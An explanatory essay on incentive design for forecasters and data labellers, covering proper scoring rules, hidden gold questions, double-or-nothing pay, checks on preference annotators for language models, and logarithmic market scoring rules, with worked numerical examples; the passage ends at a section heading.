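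A requester who could charge workers for bad results would avoid nearly all of this expense. Subtracting 41.7 cents from every payment leaves the differences between payments unchanged, so workers have the same incentive to be honest and careful. A worker who says 50% then gets nothing, and a careful one gets 5 cents on average, which is the value of her effort. But the careful worker earns 11.7 cents when she is right and owes 21.7 cents when she is wrong, which the requester cannot collect under limited liability.

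The requester also can't keep the reduced payments and waive the charges, because the worker would then have nothing to lose by claiming certainty. A guesser who said 100% would get 13.9 cents half the time, and a careful worker who said 100% would get it 80% of the time. The average difference of 4.2 cents would not make up for the effort of looking, so the worker would guess and claim to be sure. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) makes the general point that cutting scores off at zero and at a maximum can remove the incentive to be honest, even when the original rules were proper.

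The table shows the example worker's payment, in cents, after a careful look. For the logarithmic rule without charges, the requester has to limit reports to between 1% and 99%, because otherwise no constant could keep the payments above zero.

| Rule | No charges: right / wrong | Average cost | Charges allowed: right / wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a correct answer | 16.7 / 0 | 13.3 | +8.3 / −8.3 | 5 |
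| Quadratic | 53.3 / 20.0 | 46.7 | +11.7 / −21.7 | 5 |
| Logarithmic, 1% to 99% | 113.7 / 77.7 | 106.5 | +12.2 / −23.8 | 5 |

### Choosing a rule to buy effort

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) asked which proper rule gives forecasters the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. They measured the incentive by how much more a forecaster can expect to be paid after doing the research than without it. Under the best rule, expected pay plotted against the forecaster's belief forms a V, whose two straight lines meet at the belief held before any research.

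On an evenly balanced question, the V-shaped rule pays the maximum if the stated probability is on the correct side of 50% and nothing if it is on the wrong side, which is the same as the bonus for correct answers. The maximum must be 16⅔ cents to make the example worker look, and no proper rule with a lower maximum would do so.

The V-shaped rule takes a less familiar form when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose a machine breaks down in 10% of weeks, and the requester asks whether it will do so next week. A worker paid the same for any correct answer could always say no and be right 90% of the time. The V-shaped rule pays nine times as much for a correct yes as for a correct no. Someone who knows only the 10% figure earns the same on average with either answer, so she can earn more only by finding out more. To set these payments, the requester needs to know the 10% figure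 but not how much the worker's research would reveal.

Li and colleagues also showed that if the best rule gives a reward for research equal to a fraction c of the maximum payment, the quadratic rule may give as little as c². The example worker is this worst case, with fractions of 0.3 and 0.09. The quadratic rule does better when research tends to move beliefs a long way. It also makes sense for a requester who doesn't know what people believe beforehand, because Li and colleagues proved that no single rule can then guarantee a reward more than 32 times as large as the quadratic rule's. That guarantee is loose, but it shows that the V-shaped rule depends on knowing where to put the point of the V.

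Like the bonus, the V-shaped rule gives a worker no reason to reveal exactly how sure she is. Li and colleagues point out that adding a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly best again. The requester could pay the example worker about 16 cents for being on the right side, plus a quadratic payment with a scale of 2 cents, at an average cost of 14.5 cents. But a worker who said 100% when she believed 80% would lose less than a tenth of a cent on average. A requester who needs exact probabilities from people who have any reason to misstate them will have to pay more.

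When a participant judges many things at once, it matters how the requester combines the scores. Li and colleagues came to this problem through peer grading, in which students mark each other's work and the teacher scores their marks against her own. The usual method is to score each item and take the average. Suppose the marking sheet has ten evenly balanced items, and a careful reading has a one-in-ten chance of settling each. With an average of V-shaped scores, careful reading raises a student's expected pay by only 5% of the maximum. If the student instead chooses one item for the teacher to score, careful reading gives the student a 65% chance of being sure of at least one item, and raises expected pay by about 33% of the maximum. Li and colleagues describe a later extension that requires several correct predictions instead of one, which resembles the batch standards used for bonuses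 in labelling work.

In these models the participant either does the research or doesn't. Together with Noarov and Weinberg, Neyman studied forecasters who can always do a little more. In their model, an expert must state the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads tomorrow, and today she can flip it as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. The flips could stand for test users who choose between two advertisements, or for runs of a weather simulation. The expert stops when one more flip would add less than c to her expected score. When flips are cheap, this happens after roughly

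√(p(1 − p) · G″(p) / 2c)

flips, where p is the coin's bias and G″(p) measures how sharply the rule's curve bends at p.

Under this formula, accuracy quickly becomes expensive. Suppose the coin is close to fair, each flip costs a hundredth of a cent, and the requester uses the quadratic rule with a scale of $1. The expert will make about 50 flips and will typically be off by 7 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many flips, and the requester has to raise the scale to $16 to make them worthwhile for her.

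Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg then compared rules, scaling them all so that an expert who made no flips would earn nothing and one who knew the bias exactly would earn the same average amount under each. If the requester wants a small average error, the best rules punish confident mistakes even more severely than the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule comes close to the best only for a requester who cares almost entirely about avoiding rare, very large errors. Li and colleagues reached a seemingly contradictory finding under a different limit on pay. They never let pay fall below zero, as in online labelling work, whereas Neyman and his co-authors allow unlimited losses, which suits a professional with money at stake.

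### Risk and outside stakes

The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy holds only for risk-neutral forecasters. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse forecaster can reduce the risk in her pay by moving her report towards 50%. If the example worker reports 80%, she receives either 53.3 or 20 cents, while a report of 50% earns her 41.7 cents for certain. If a payment has to quadruple to be worth twice as much to her, she does best to report about 74% when she believes 80%.

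The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, addresses this by making the participant's score her chance of winning a fixed prize. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, anyone who prefers winning should want the highest chance of it, whatever her attitude to risk. With the quadratic formula, the example worker has a 75% chance of the prize if she says 50%, and an average chance of 84% if she looks carefully and reports 80%. A prize of 55.6 cents is still enough to make the careful look worthwhile.

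Lottery tickets don't help when the participant has something else riding on the outcome. A stallholder who will lose a day's sales if it rains might overstate the chance of rain so that her forecast pays more if she loses those sales. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that both the quadratic and binarized rules require participants to have no such stake, and that the quadratic rule also requires them to be indifferent to risk. The binarized rule still relies on people combining probabilities correctly, and economists have argued over whether they do.

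### When participants see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each student the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for instance 80%, and then asked her to state the chance that it was red. She had nothing to research or calculate at this stage, so any answer other than the chance she had been told was a false report. The prize was $8, and the instructions said that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning it.

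One group could also see the chance of winning the prize for each possible report. A student who reported an 80% chance of red would have a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue. In this group, 41.5% of the reports were false, and 85% of the students gave at least one false report in ten rounds. When the true chance was not 50%, false reports more often moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. Another group did the same task without seeing these numbers. Only 21.7% of their reports were false, and they showed no pull towards 50%.

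The incentives seem to have led students away from the truth. Reporting 70% instead of 80% cuts the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue, which looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. Some students told the researchers that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Students' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, did not predict who would do this.

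Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. For true chances other than 50%, it lowered the rate of false reports from 52.8% to 39.8%, still above the 20.3% among students who saw no numbers. So confusion about combining the chances explains only part of the effect. The pattern was similar under the ordinary quadratic rule, where 39.2% of reports were false when students saw the incentives and 25.6% when they didn't.

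This kind of distortion can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which people did sums and then estimated how they ranked against others. When participants did not see the numbers about incentives, men put their probability of having come first about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

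Danz and colleagues also tried telling students how the computer would draw the winner without telling them the chance of winning that each report gave. This kept false reports down to 24.5%. Another group also started without these numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The benefit of withholding the numbers may therefore fade among regular forecasters, who could learn in the same way from seeing their scores each week.

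The students in the experiment already knew the right answer, so payment could not motivate them to research it. It could only leave their reports unchanged or distort them. The experiment therefore does not show that requesters should stop paying for accuracy. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid reports of beliefs were better than unpaid ones, and proper scoring rules did better than improper ones. But their 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports in practice.

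### Very high stakes

If the pay curve is too flat to hold people's attention, a requester could raise the stakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how much this helps with reasoning by giving 1,236 students in Nairobi short problems that people often get wrong, first for no bonus and then for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus, which was more than a typical month's income for these students, led them to spend about 40% longer on the problems. But their answers improved clearly in only one of the six tasks, a pair of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Even at the highest stakes, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Enke and colleagues also surveyed 68 researchers and students, who had expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% when it was multiplied by 100.

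In one of the tasks, students had to estimate a probability, as they would for a forecasting question. They were given the share of women who have breast cancer and the error rates of a screening test, and had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result was to have the disease. The answer is about 8%, and most people give a much higher figure. Students earned a fixed sum for coming within two points of the correct figure, instead of being paid under a proper scoring rule. Enke and colleagues chose this payment partly because people seem to understand simpler rules better. Extra time did little for students who didn't know how to combine the numbers, much as replaying a recording did little for workers who couldn't follow the accent.

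These problems took minutes and gave participants nothing to look up. A forecaster with a month's income at stake could read reports, build a model or ask someone who knows, and the experiment did not test how much that would help. When the difficulty is in the reasoning, rewording the question may improve answers more than a larger bonus would. In the screening problem and a similar one about car accidents, 11% of answers were roughly right when the question used percentages, compared with 26% when it used counts of people and a diagram. The hundredfold bonus made no clear difference with either version.

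## Hidden test questions: paying labellers on a checked sample

Scoring rules and bonuses for correct answers both require known answers. A requester who buys labels can get the correct answers for a small share of the items, hide these "gold questions" among the rest, and pay each worker according to how well she does on them. Since the worker can't tell which items are gold questions, she has a reason to treat every item as if it counted toward her pay.

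Suppose one item in ten is a gold question. The example worker still needs an extra 5 cents per item on average to look carefully, but a correct answer earns the bonus only a tenth of the time. The bonus must therefore be ten times as large, $1.67 instead of 16⅔ cents. Over a job of 100 items, a careful worker gets about eight of the ten gold questions right and earns $13.33 on average, the same as if the requester checked every answer. A guesser averages $8.33, and the $5 difference covers the effort of looking carefully at all 100 items.

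The careful worker's pay is less predictable, though, because it depends on ten items, and its standard deviation rises from 67 cents to $2.11. The requester already knows the ten gold answers, so the $13.33 buys only 90 new labels, at 14.8 cents each.

More gold questions would make pay less variable but waste more answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels each worker provides. That means ten gold questions for 100 labels, as in the example, and 30 for 900. The rule comes from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing the price of a product, in which the requester judges workers by their gold answers alone.

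### Double or nothing

A worker who gets a bonus for correct answers has no reason to leave a question blank, so the requester receives her guesses along with her real answers. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) presents a payment rule that gives her a reason to skip the questions she is unsure about.

The requester first chooses a threshold T, the level of confidence below which it would rather have no answer. It then adds an "I'm not sure" option to every question. When the worker has finished, the requester looks at her results on the G gold questions and gives each one a score: 1/T for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer. If M is the most she can earn, her pay is

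M · Tᴳ · (the G scores multiplied together).

With a threshold of 3/4, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, pay starts at 80 × (3/4)³ = 33.75 cents. Each correct gold answer raises it by a third, to 45, then 60, then 80 cents. A skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. With a threshold of 1/2, each correct answer doubles the pay, which explains the rule's name.

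Answering a gold question with confidence p multiplies the worker's expected pay by p/T, while skipping it leaves her expected pay unchanged. So she gains by answering when p is above T and loses when it is below. With the threshold T at 3/4, an answer she is 80% sure of raises her expected pay by about 7%, and one she is 60% sure of cuts it by a fifth. Because the scores multiply, her best choice on one question does not depend on the others, as long as her chances of being right on them are independent. She doesn't know which questions are gold, but the same choices are best whichever ones they are.

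With a threshold of 1/2, workers would never skip a yes/no question, because the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right. A requester who wants workers to skip questions they can only guess at has to set T above 1/2. On a question with ten options, where a guess is right 10% of the time, 1/2 is a demanding threshold.

### Why the scores multiply

Adding up payments for each question would also make workers skip at the right point. With the same 80-cent maximum, this rule would pay 26.7 cents for each right answer, 20 cents for each skip and nothing for each wrong answer. A worker who is 75% sure, the intended threshold for skipping, would expect 20 cents whether she answers or skips.

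The additive rule pays more than double or nothing to people who contribute nothing. Someone who guesses on all three gold questions earns an average of 40 cents under the additive rule and 10 cents under double or nothing, since she has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. Someone who skips everything gets 60 cents under the additive rule and 33.75 cents under double or nothing. Each extra gold question halves a guesser's average pay under double or nothing but doesn't change it under the additive rule.

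Shah and Zhou proved that their rule is the only one that makes workers skip at the threshold and also meets a condition they call no free lunch. Under this condition, a worker receives the minimum payment if she answers at least one gold question and all her answers to gold questions are wrong. Together, the two requirements imply a much harsher penalty, which wipes out the pay for a single mistake.

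The proof starts from a worker whose confidence in one question is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, because slightly more confidence should make her answer and slightly less should make her skip. Hence

T · (pay if right) + (1 − T) · (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Shah and Zhou show that this has to hold for every possible set of results on the other gold questions, not just on average, because the rule must work however confident the worker is about those questions.

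Suppose there are two gold questions and the worker has got the first one wrong. If she skips the second, her pay is zero under the no-free-lunch rule, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both terms on the left must also be zero. A wrong answer followed by a right one therefore pays nothing. Repeating this step shows that a wrong answer leads to zero pay with any number of gold questions. The equation then reduces to T · (pay if right) = pay if skipped, so a right answer must multiply the pay by 1/T. The maximum payment determines the starting sum.

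Shah and Zhou proved that no rule can pay nothing to someone who skips every question and still make people skip honestly. A worker whose confidence is below the threshold on every question would earn nothing by skipping, so she would do better to guess. The requester therefore pays her 33.75 cents to skip instead. Among all the rules that make people skip at the threshold, double or nothing makes this payment as small as possible for a given maximum.

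### What the rule costs when care is costly

Shah and Zhou assume that a worker already knows how sure she is of each answer. The worker in this example has to put in 5 cents' worth of effort per question to become 80% sure, and the 80-cent maximum payment is far too small to make that worthwhile. In a job of 30 questions, three of them gold, looking carefully at every question raises her expected pay from 33.75 cents to 41 cents but takes $1.50 worth of effort. The table shows the maximum payment that would make the effort worthwhile under each rule.

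| Rule | Threshold | Maximum for the 30 questions | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2 | $5.00 | 13.3 cents |
| Double or nothing | 1/2 | $3.88 | 6.6 cents |
| Additive | 3/4 | $30.00 | 80 cents |
| Double or nothing | 3/4 | $16.64 | 28.4 cents |

With a threshold of 1/2, the additive rule is the ordinary bonus for correct answers. Double or nothing becomes a batch standard, since the worker never gains by skipping and is paid only if she gets all three gold questions right. It costs half as much as the additive rule because a guesser rarely passes, but a worker who looks carefully at all 30 questions still has a 49% chance of earning nothing.

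The higher threshold is expensive here because a careful look makes the worker only 80% sure, just above the threshold, while she is paid well for admitting she doesn't know. If care made her 95% sure, double or nothing with a threshold of 3/4 would cost 9.8 cents an answer. This scheme suits jobs in which people either know the answer after a careful look or can tell that they don't.

All these calculations also depend on the requester knowing how burdensome workers find careful labelling. Yin and colleagues, who analyse hidden checks on people labelling with an AI's help, found that misjudging this may lead the requester to set a wasteful bonus or checking rate, but that the checks still get some effort from workers.

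### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in 2013 on nine tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, sorting 85 pictures of dogs by breed, copying out licence plates and transcribing short audio clips. For each task, 35 workers worked under each of three schemes, for a total of 945 pieces of work. One scheme had no skip option and paid a fixed amount for each correct answer to a gold question. The second was double or nothing.

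The third scheme let workers say how sure they were. In the bridge task, an "absolutely sure" answer raised the bonus by 50% if it was right and reduced it to zero if it was wrong. A "moderately sure" answer raised the bonus by 40% if right and halved it if wrong. A worker then does best to skip when she is less than 56% sure, choose "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that. Here too, Shah and Zhou proved that only one payment rule satisfies a version of the no-free-lunch condition for a given set of thresholds.

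Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total cost was about the same or lower in most tasks. Some of that improvement comes from people skipping the questions they find hardest. Shah and Zhou therefore also compared majority votes of three to eleven workers on the five multiple-choice tasks, counting every question. The votes were more accurate under double or nothing in most cases, often with half as many errors or fewer.

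They call the experiments preliminary. A worker who has only a few minutes with an unfamiliar rule, and a few cents at stake, can't be expected to work out the best strategy. They doubt that moderately different payments would have changed the results much. They think the guarantee matters over the long run, when workers have had time to look for ways to cheat.

The design also doesn't show how much the payment rule contributed. The comparison group had neither the rule nor an "I'm not sure" option, so a skip option with simple additive pay might have done as well. A group with that combination would have settled the question. The paper's simulations, in which skipping improves the majority vote, don't settle it, because the simulated workers skip below the confidence threshold by assumption.

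The proof assumes that workers care only about average pay. Shah and Zhou argue that people do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so luck evens out. That is reasonable for a 20-cent bonus, but less so for a day-long job, where one slip on a gold question could cost a day's pay. They also give a version of the rule for workers who dislike risk, but the requester must know exactly how much those workers dislike it.

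### Labels on which people may rightly disagree

Gold questions are harder to write when developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, ask people which of two replies is better. If 60% of careful people prefer one reply and 40% the other, a careful annotator will agree with a careful expert 52% of the time, and one who answers at random will agree 50% of the time. The developer can't judge an annotator by the finished model either, because the model learns from many people's labels mixed together.

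*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many answers an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful annotator from a partly careful one, who labels, say, 80% or 90% of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. On three of the four preference datasets examined, the number was between 100 and 500, even for a checker who knew exactly what share of people preferred each reply. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week would need a few hundred checks a week, and a company that could afford those might as well have the experts do the labelling. Far fewer checks were enough on the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner.

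Their alternative is to show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often she gives the same answer. They call this self-consistency monitoring. If she is careful on a share η of the pairs, the chance that her two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how unstable a careful person's opinions are. At δ = 0 a careful annotator always repeats herself, and at δ = 1 she is no more consistent than a coin. The method doesn't require her to agree with anybody else. It beats expert checks whenever careful annotators are more consistent with themselves than with the expert, which is most likely when the replies are close in quality.

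The number of repeated pairs needed to tell a careful annotator from a less careful one depends on δ. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches herself 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error each way would take about 110 repeated pairs. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves only 68% of the time. If they were careful throughout, δ was 0.64. At that level, the same two annotators would match themselves 68% and 64% of the time, and telling them apart would take about 1,900 repeated pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in some of their simulations.

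The model also assumes that careless people answer at random. An annotator who always picks the first reply is perfectly consistent without reading anything. Swapping the order of the replies the second time would catch her, but it wouldn't catch someone who always picks the longer reply. Paying for consistency makes these shortcuts attractive, so requesters would need to combine repeated pairs with some other check.

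### From a measure of care to a payment

Liu, Wang and colleagues then compared two ways of tying pay to measured care. A binary contract pays a base amount plus a fixed bonus for passing a test, and a linear contract raises pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extended the analysis of the binary contract to other ways of estimating care, including gold questions.

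The benchmark in both papers is a requester who can see exactly how careful the annotator is and pays for that directly. A requester who sees only n checks does worse. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear contract, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear contract and to about 44% under a binary one. These rates are for large n, so they can't be used to tell which contract is better at a particular small number of checks.

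The binary contract improves slowly as checks are added because the annotator adjusts her effort. Suppose she earns a bonus for matching herself on at least 80% of the repeated pairs. With ten repeats, luck plays a large part, so she has reason to aim well above 80%. With a thousand, she can take less care and aim just above 80%. If she kept taking the same care, more checks would nearly eliminate the risk of failing by bad luck. Because she takes less, some risk remains, and an annotator who dislikes risk wants to be paid for it. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found that the shortfall disappears much faster when the worker can choose among only a few levels of effort.

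This is compatible with the example, in which batch standards cost much less than paying for each correct answer, because the assumptions differ. The example worker is risk-neutral and is expensive because she can collect money by guessing. In the two contract models, the annotator is expensive because of a dislike of risk, and the range of possible payments is assumed to be wide enough not to get in the way. Liu, Wang and colleagues confirm that with a risk-neutral annotator and unrestricted payments the shortfall is zero for any number of checks, just as the example requester who could levy fines paid only 5 cents. Which contract is cheaper for a real labelling job depends on whether risk or the zero floor matters more, and the evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations. Liu, Cai and colleagues also see an advantage that the rates leave out, because the binary contract's pass mark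 gives the requester clearer control over how careful the annotator will be.

### A test with 90 annotators

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their model that gold questions should have answers nearly everyone accepts and should look like the rest of the job. To find such questions among preference labels, they used a reward model, which is trained on earlier human judgments to predict which reply people will prefer, and picked the pairs with the most certain predictions. In most of six preference datasets, the predictions matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then review the selected pairs.

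The researchers tried this on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each of 90 annotators saw nine pairs of replies to troubling requests, such as how to smuggle weapons through customs, and chose the safer reply in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold. For 45 annotators, these were ordinary-looking pairs that the program had selected. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence saying that this was an attention check and which reply to pick. Annotators who got both gold pairs right earned a bonus worth half the base pay, and the task description told everyone to expect such a check. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score them too.

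| Gold questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking pairs separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, but the difference between the two gaps is 4 points, about a quarter of one answer out of seven. With 45 people in each group, it could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. It shows only that people who pass gold questions tend to do better on the rest of the job.

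Sorting people in this way is useful in itself, and large projects use checks to decide who stays. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators began with ten training tasks, 9.4% of which were attention tests, and also had to explain their choices in their own words. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The threat of removal is also an incentive for annotators who want more work, though its monetary value is hard to estimate.

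### Where gold questions fail

Hidden test questions work only while workers can't tell them from ordinary ones. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), when a large job contains few of these "gold" questions, workers can work together to identify them and answer only those carefully. Suppose 300 workers each label 100 pictures, including ten gold ones from a pool of 50, and each ordinary picture goes to three workers. Each gold picture then goes to 60 workers on average. Two workers who compare their pictures will find on average two gold ones in common and fewer than one ordinary one, so a picture they have both seen is probably gold.

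Workers can earn much more if they recognise the gold questions. At $1.67 per correct gold answer, the example worker nets $8.33 on 100 items if she looks carefully at all of them. If she can recognise the ten gold questions, she spends 50 cents of effort on those, guesses the rest and nets $12.83. She looks careful to the requester because of her gold score, but 90 of her labels are random guesses. Larger bonuses give workers more reason to tell each other which questions are gold.

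A larger pool would make gold questions harder for workers to spot, but requesters usually write them by hand, according to *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014). The paper proposes starting with a small set and having the crowd label more. Each new gold question then needs several answers, because workers make mistakes. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe work in which a program generates gold questions at a lower cost per question.

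A requester can also choose which items to check after the work is finished and pay an expert to label them, so workers can't recognise the test questions as they work. But an expert who charges 50 cents an item and checks one label in ten adds 5 cents to the average cost of a label, and the expert's work can't be reused as a gold question can. Reuse makes gold questions cheaper, but it also lets workers learn to recognise them.

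Requesters also tend to choose easy gold questions, because their answers are the least disputable. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), studio directors chose clips whose emotion any attentive listener should recognise, and the project hid two in each set. Such clips help identify people who aren't listening, but reveal little about who takes care with difficult clips. *How Many Workers to Ask?* found that good workers did much better than poor ones on relatively hard items, but hardly any better on easy ones.

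Easy gold questions also weaken the incentive to take care. When care raises her accuracy only from 90% to 95%, the example worker needs a $1 bonus, or $10 if the requester checks one answer in ten. Harder gold questions would distinguish between workers better, but their answer key is more likely to be wrong. Under double or nothing, a single mistake in the key would eliminate the bonus of every worker who answered that question correctly and was checked on it.

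Gold questions can do more when workers see their results. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around the faces in photographs, some of which had as many as 14, and found that accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Of the five remedies they tried, only visible gold, meaning test questions with immediate feedback, raised quality. Paying more for photographs with more faces, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task and having workers improve on one another's boxes did not. The best version of visible gold tested workers at the start and again as they worked, with warnings and bonuses tied to their results, and raised the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over the same task without gold.

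## Prediction markets: paying for changes to a shared forecast

With bonuses, scoring rules and gold questions, a requester pays people individually. A requester who asks ten people the same question pays for ten answers and then has to combine them. A prediction market has a single forecast that everyone can see, and people earn money by correcting it.

The basic contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives the example of a contract on whether American unemployment will be above 10% in a certain month. A trader who puts the chance at 70%, and cares only about average earnings, should buy at any price under 70 cents and sell at any price over it. At 60 cents, she expects to make 10 cents on every contract she buys. Buying pushes the price up and selling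 pushes it down, and the price at which trading settles serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. This estimate is rough because people who bet more money have more influence on it.

### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction-market companies, use an order book, which is a list of the offers that traders have posted. If one person offers 60 cents for a yes contract and another offers 40 cents for a no contract, their money adds up to the dollar that the winner will collect. The company takes no side and risks no money on the outcome, but a trade can't happen unless someone wants the other side of the bet.

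An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. It raises the price after someone buys and lowers it after someone sells. It can lose money to well-informed traders, and a sponsor has to cover the loss. Polymarket has used both automated market makers and order books, which match traders with each other.

The standard automated market maker comes from Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. It is a scoring rule that people use in turn. Anyone can replace the current forecast at any time, as long as they agree to pay the last forecaster what the scoring rule owes for the old forecast. When the answer becomes known, each trader therefore receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference is

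b · ln(new probability / old probability),

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that happened, and b sets the scale. A trader who raises the chance of yes from 50% to 80% gains 0.47b if the answer is yes. If it is no, she has cut the probability of the true outcome from 50% to 20%, and she loses 0.92b.

A trader can't change the forecast she is replacing, so subtracting its score from hers doesn't change which report is best for her, and she still does best by reporting what she believes. A trader who agrees with the current forecast leaves it alone and earns nothing. Under the quadratic rule without charges, the example worker could collect 41.7 cents for saying 50%, which was most of what the requester paid.

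The sponsor's cost has a ceiling because the payments cancel. If three traders move the probability of the true outcome from 50% to p₁, then to p₂ and then to p₃, the sponsor pays them

b ln(p₁/0.5) + b ln(p₂/p₁) + b ln(p₃/p₂) = b ln(p₃/0.5).

Only the first and last forecasts remain. Since p₃ can't be more than 1, the sponsor loses at most b ln 2, or about 0.69b, however many people trade. With N equally likely outcomes, the limit is b ln N.

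A sponsor who already knows something about the likely outcome can expect to pay less. If a machine breaks down in 10% of weeks, and the market on next week opens at 10%, the sponsor's expected loss is at most 0.33b. The sponsor could still lose 2.3b in a single week if the machine breaks down and the traders predicted it.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives two reasons for preferring the logarithmic version. First, a sponsor who has paid for forecasts of rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday can let people bet on every combination of the three at no extra expected cost. Second, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday leaves the forecast for Monday unchanged, so people can correct the part they know about without disturbing the rest. With many questions, though, there are so many combinations that keeping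 the prices up to date is a hard computing problem.

### Buying two careful looks

Suppose two people like the example worker arrive at a market that opens at 50%. Each can spend 5 cents' worth of effort on a look that is right 80% of the time. The first trader looks and moves the price of the answer she saw to 80%. If the second trader sees the same answer, he moves it to 94%. If he sees the opposite, the two looks cancel out and he moves it back to 50%.

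The sponsor must set b at 39.5 cents to make the second look worthwhile. The table shows each person's gain or loss in cents, before counting the effort.

| What happens | Chance | First trader | Second trader | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 64% | +18.6 | +6.4 | −25.0 |
| Only the first is right | 16% | +18.6 | −18.6 | 0 |
| Only the second is right | 16% | −36.2 | +36.2 | 0 |
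| Both are wrong | 4% | −36.2 | −48.3 | +84.5 |
| Average | | +7.6 | +5.0 | −12.6 |

The sponsor loses 12.6 cents on average and at most 27.4 cents (b ln 2). Two labels from workers who earn a bonus for correct answers would cost 26.7 cents on average.

Most of the saving comes from the traders' stakes. Unlike the bonus-paid worker, a trader who hasn't looked can't expect to earn anything, because she gets nothing if she leaves the price alone and loses money on average if she moves it. A requester who could charge people for bad forecasts, and who scored these two separately, would need only 10 cents.

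The rest of the difference comes from overlap. The second look partly repeats the first, so at this scale the second trader expects 5 cents, while two people scored separately would expect 7.6 cents each. But the smaller reward also means b has to be 39.5 cents, when 25.9 would be enough for one look. With exactly two careful people, the market therefore costs slightly more than separate scores with charges.

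The market does better when the sponsor doesn't know who will take part or what information they have in common. Conitzer (2009) points out in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* that scoring people separately means paying repeatedly for the same information. If ten people read one news report and all raise their forecast from 50% to 80%, separate scores at this scale would cost about 76 cents. The market pays 7.6 cents to the first person and nothing to the others.

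Traders can also see from the price where more work is needed. A careful look is worth 7.6 cents to a trader when the price is 50%, but only 1.8 cents at 94%, which is too little to justify the effort. So a third trader would look only if the first two had disagreed. If such traders kept arriving, they would stop once the price reached 94% or 6%, after about three looks on average, and the sponsor would pay about 18½ cents. A requester could do the same with labels by buying them one at a time until one answer led by two, but at 13.3 cents each they would cost about 39 cents.

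The deposits are a serious obstacle for ordinary labelling work. Hanson requires traders to deposit the most they could lose, so the first trader puts down 36.2 cents to earn 7.6 cents on average, with a one-in-five chance of losing the deposit. A worker with 100 pictures to label would have to put down about $36. If the requester could check only a tenth of the answers, b would have to be ten times as large, and so would the deposits.

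### Why anyone trades

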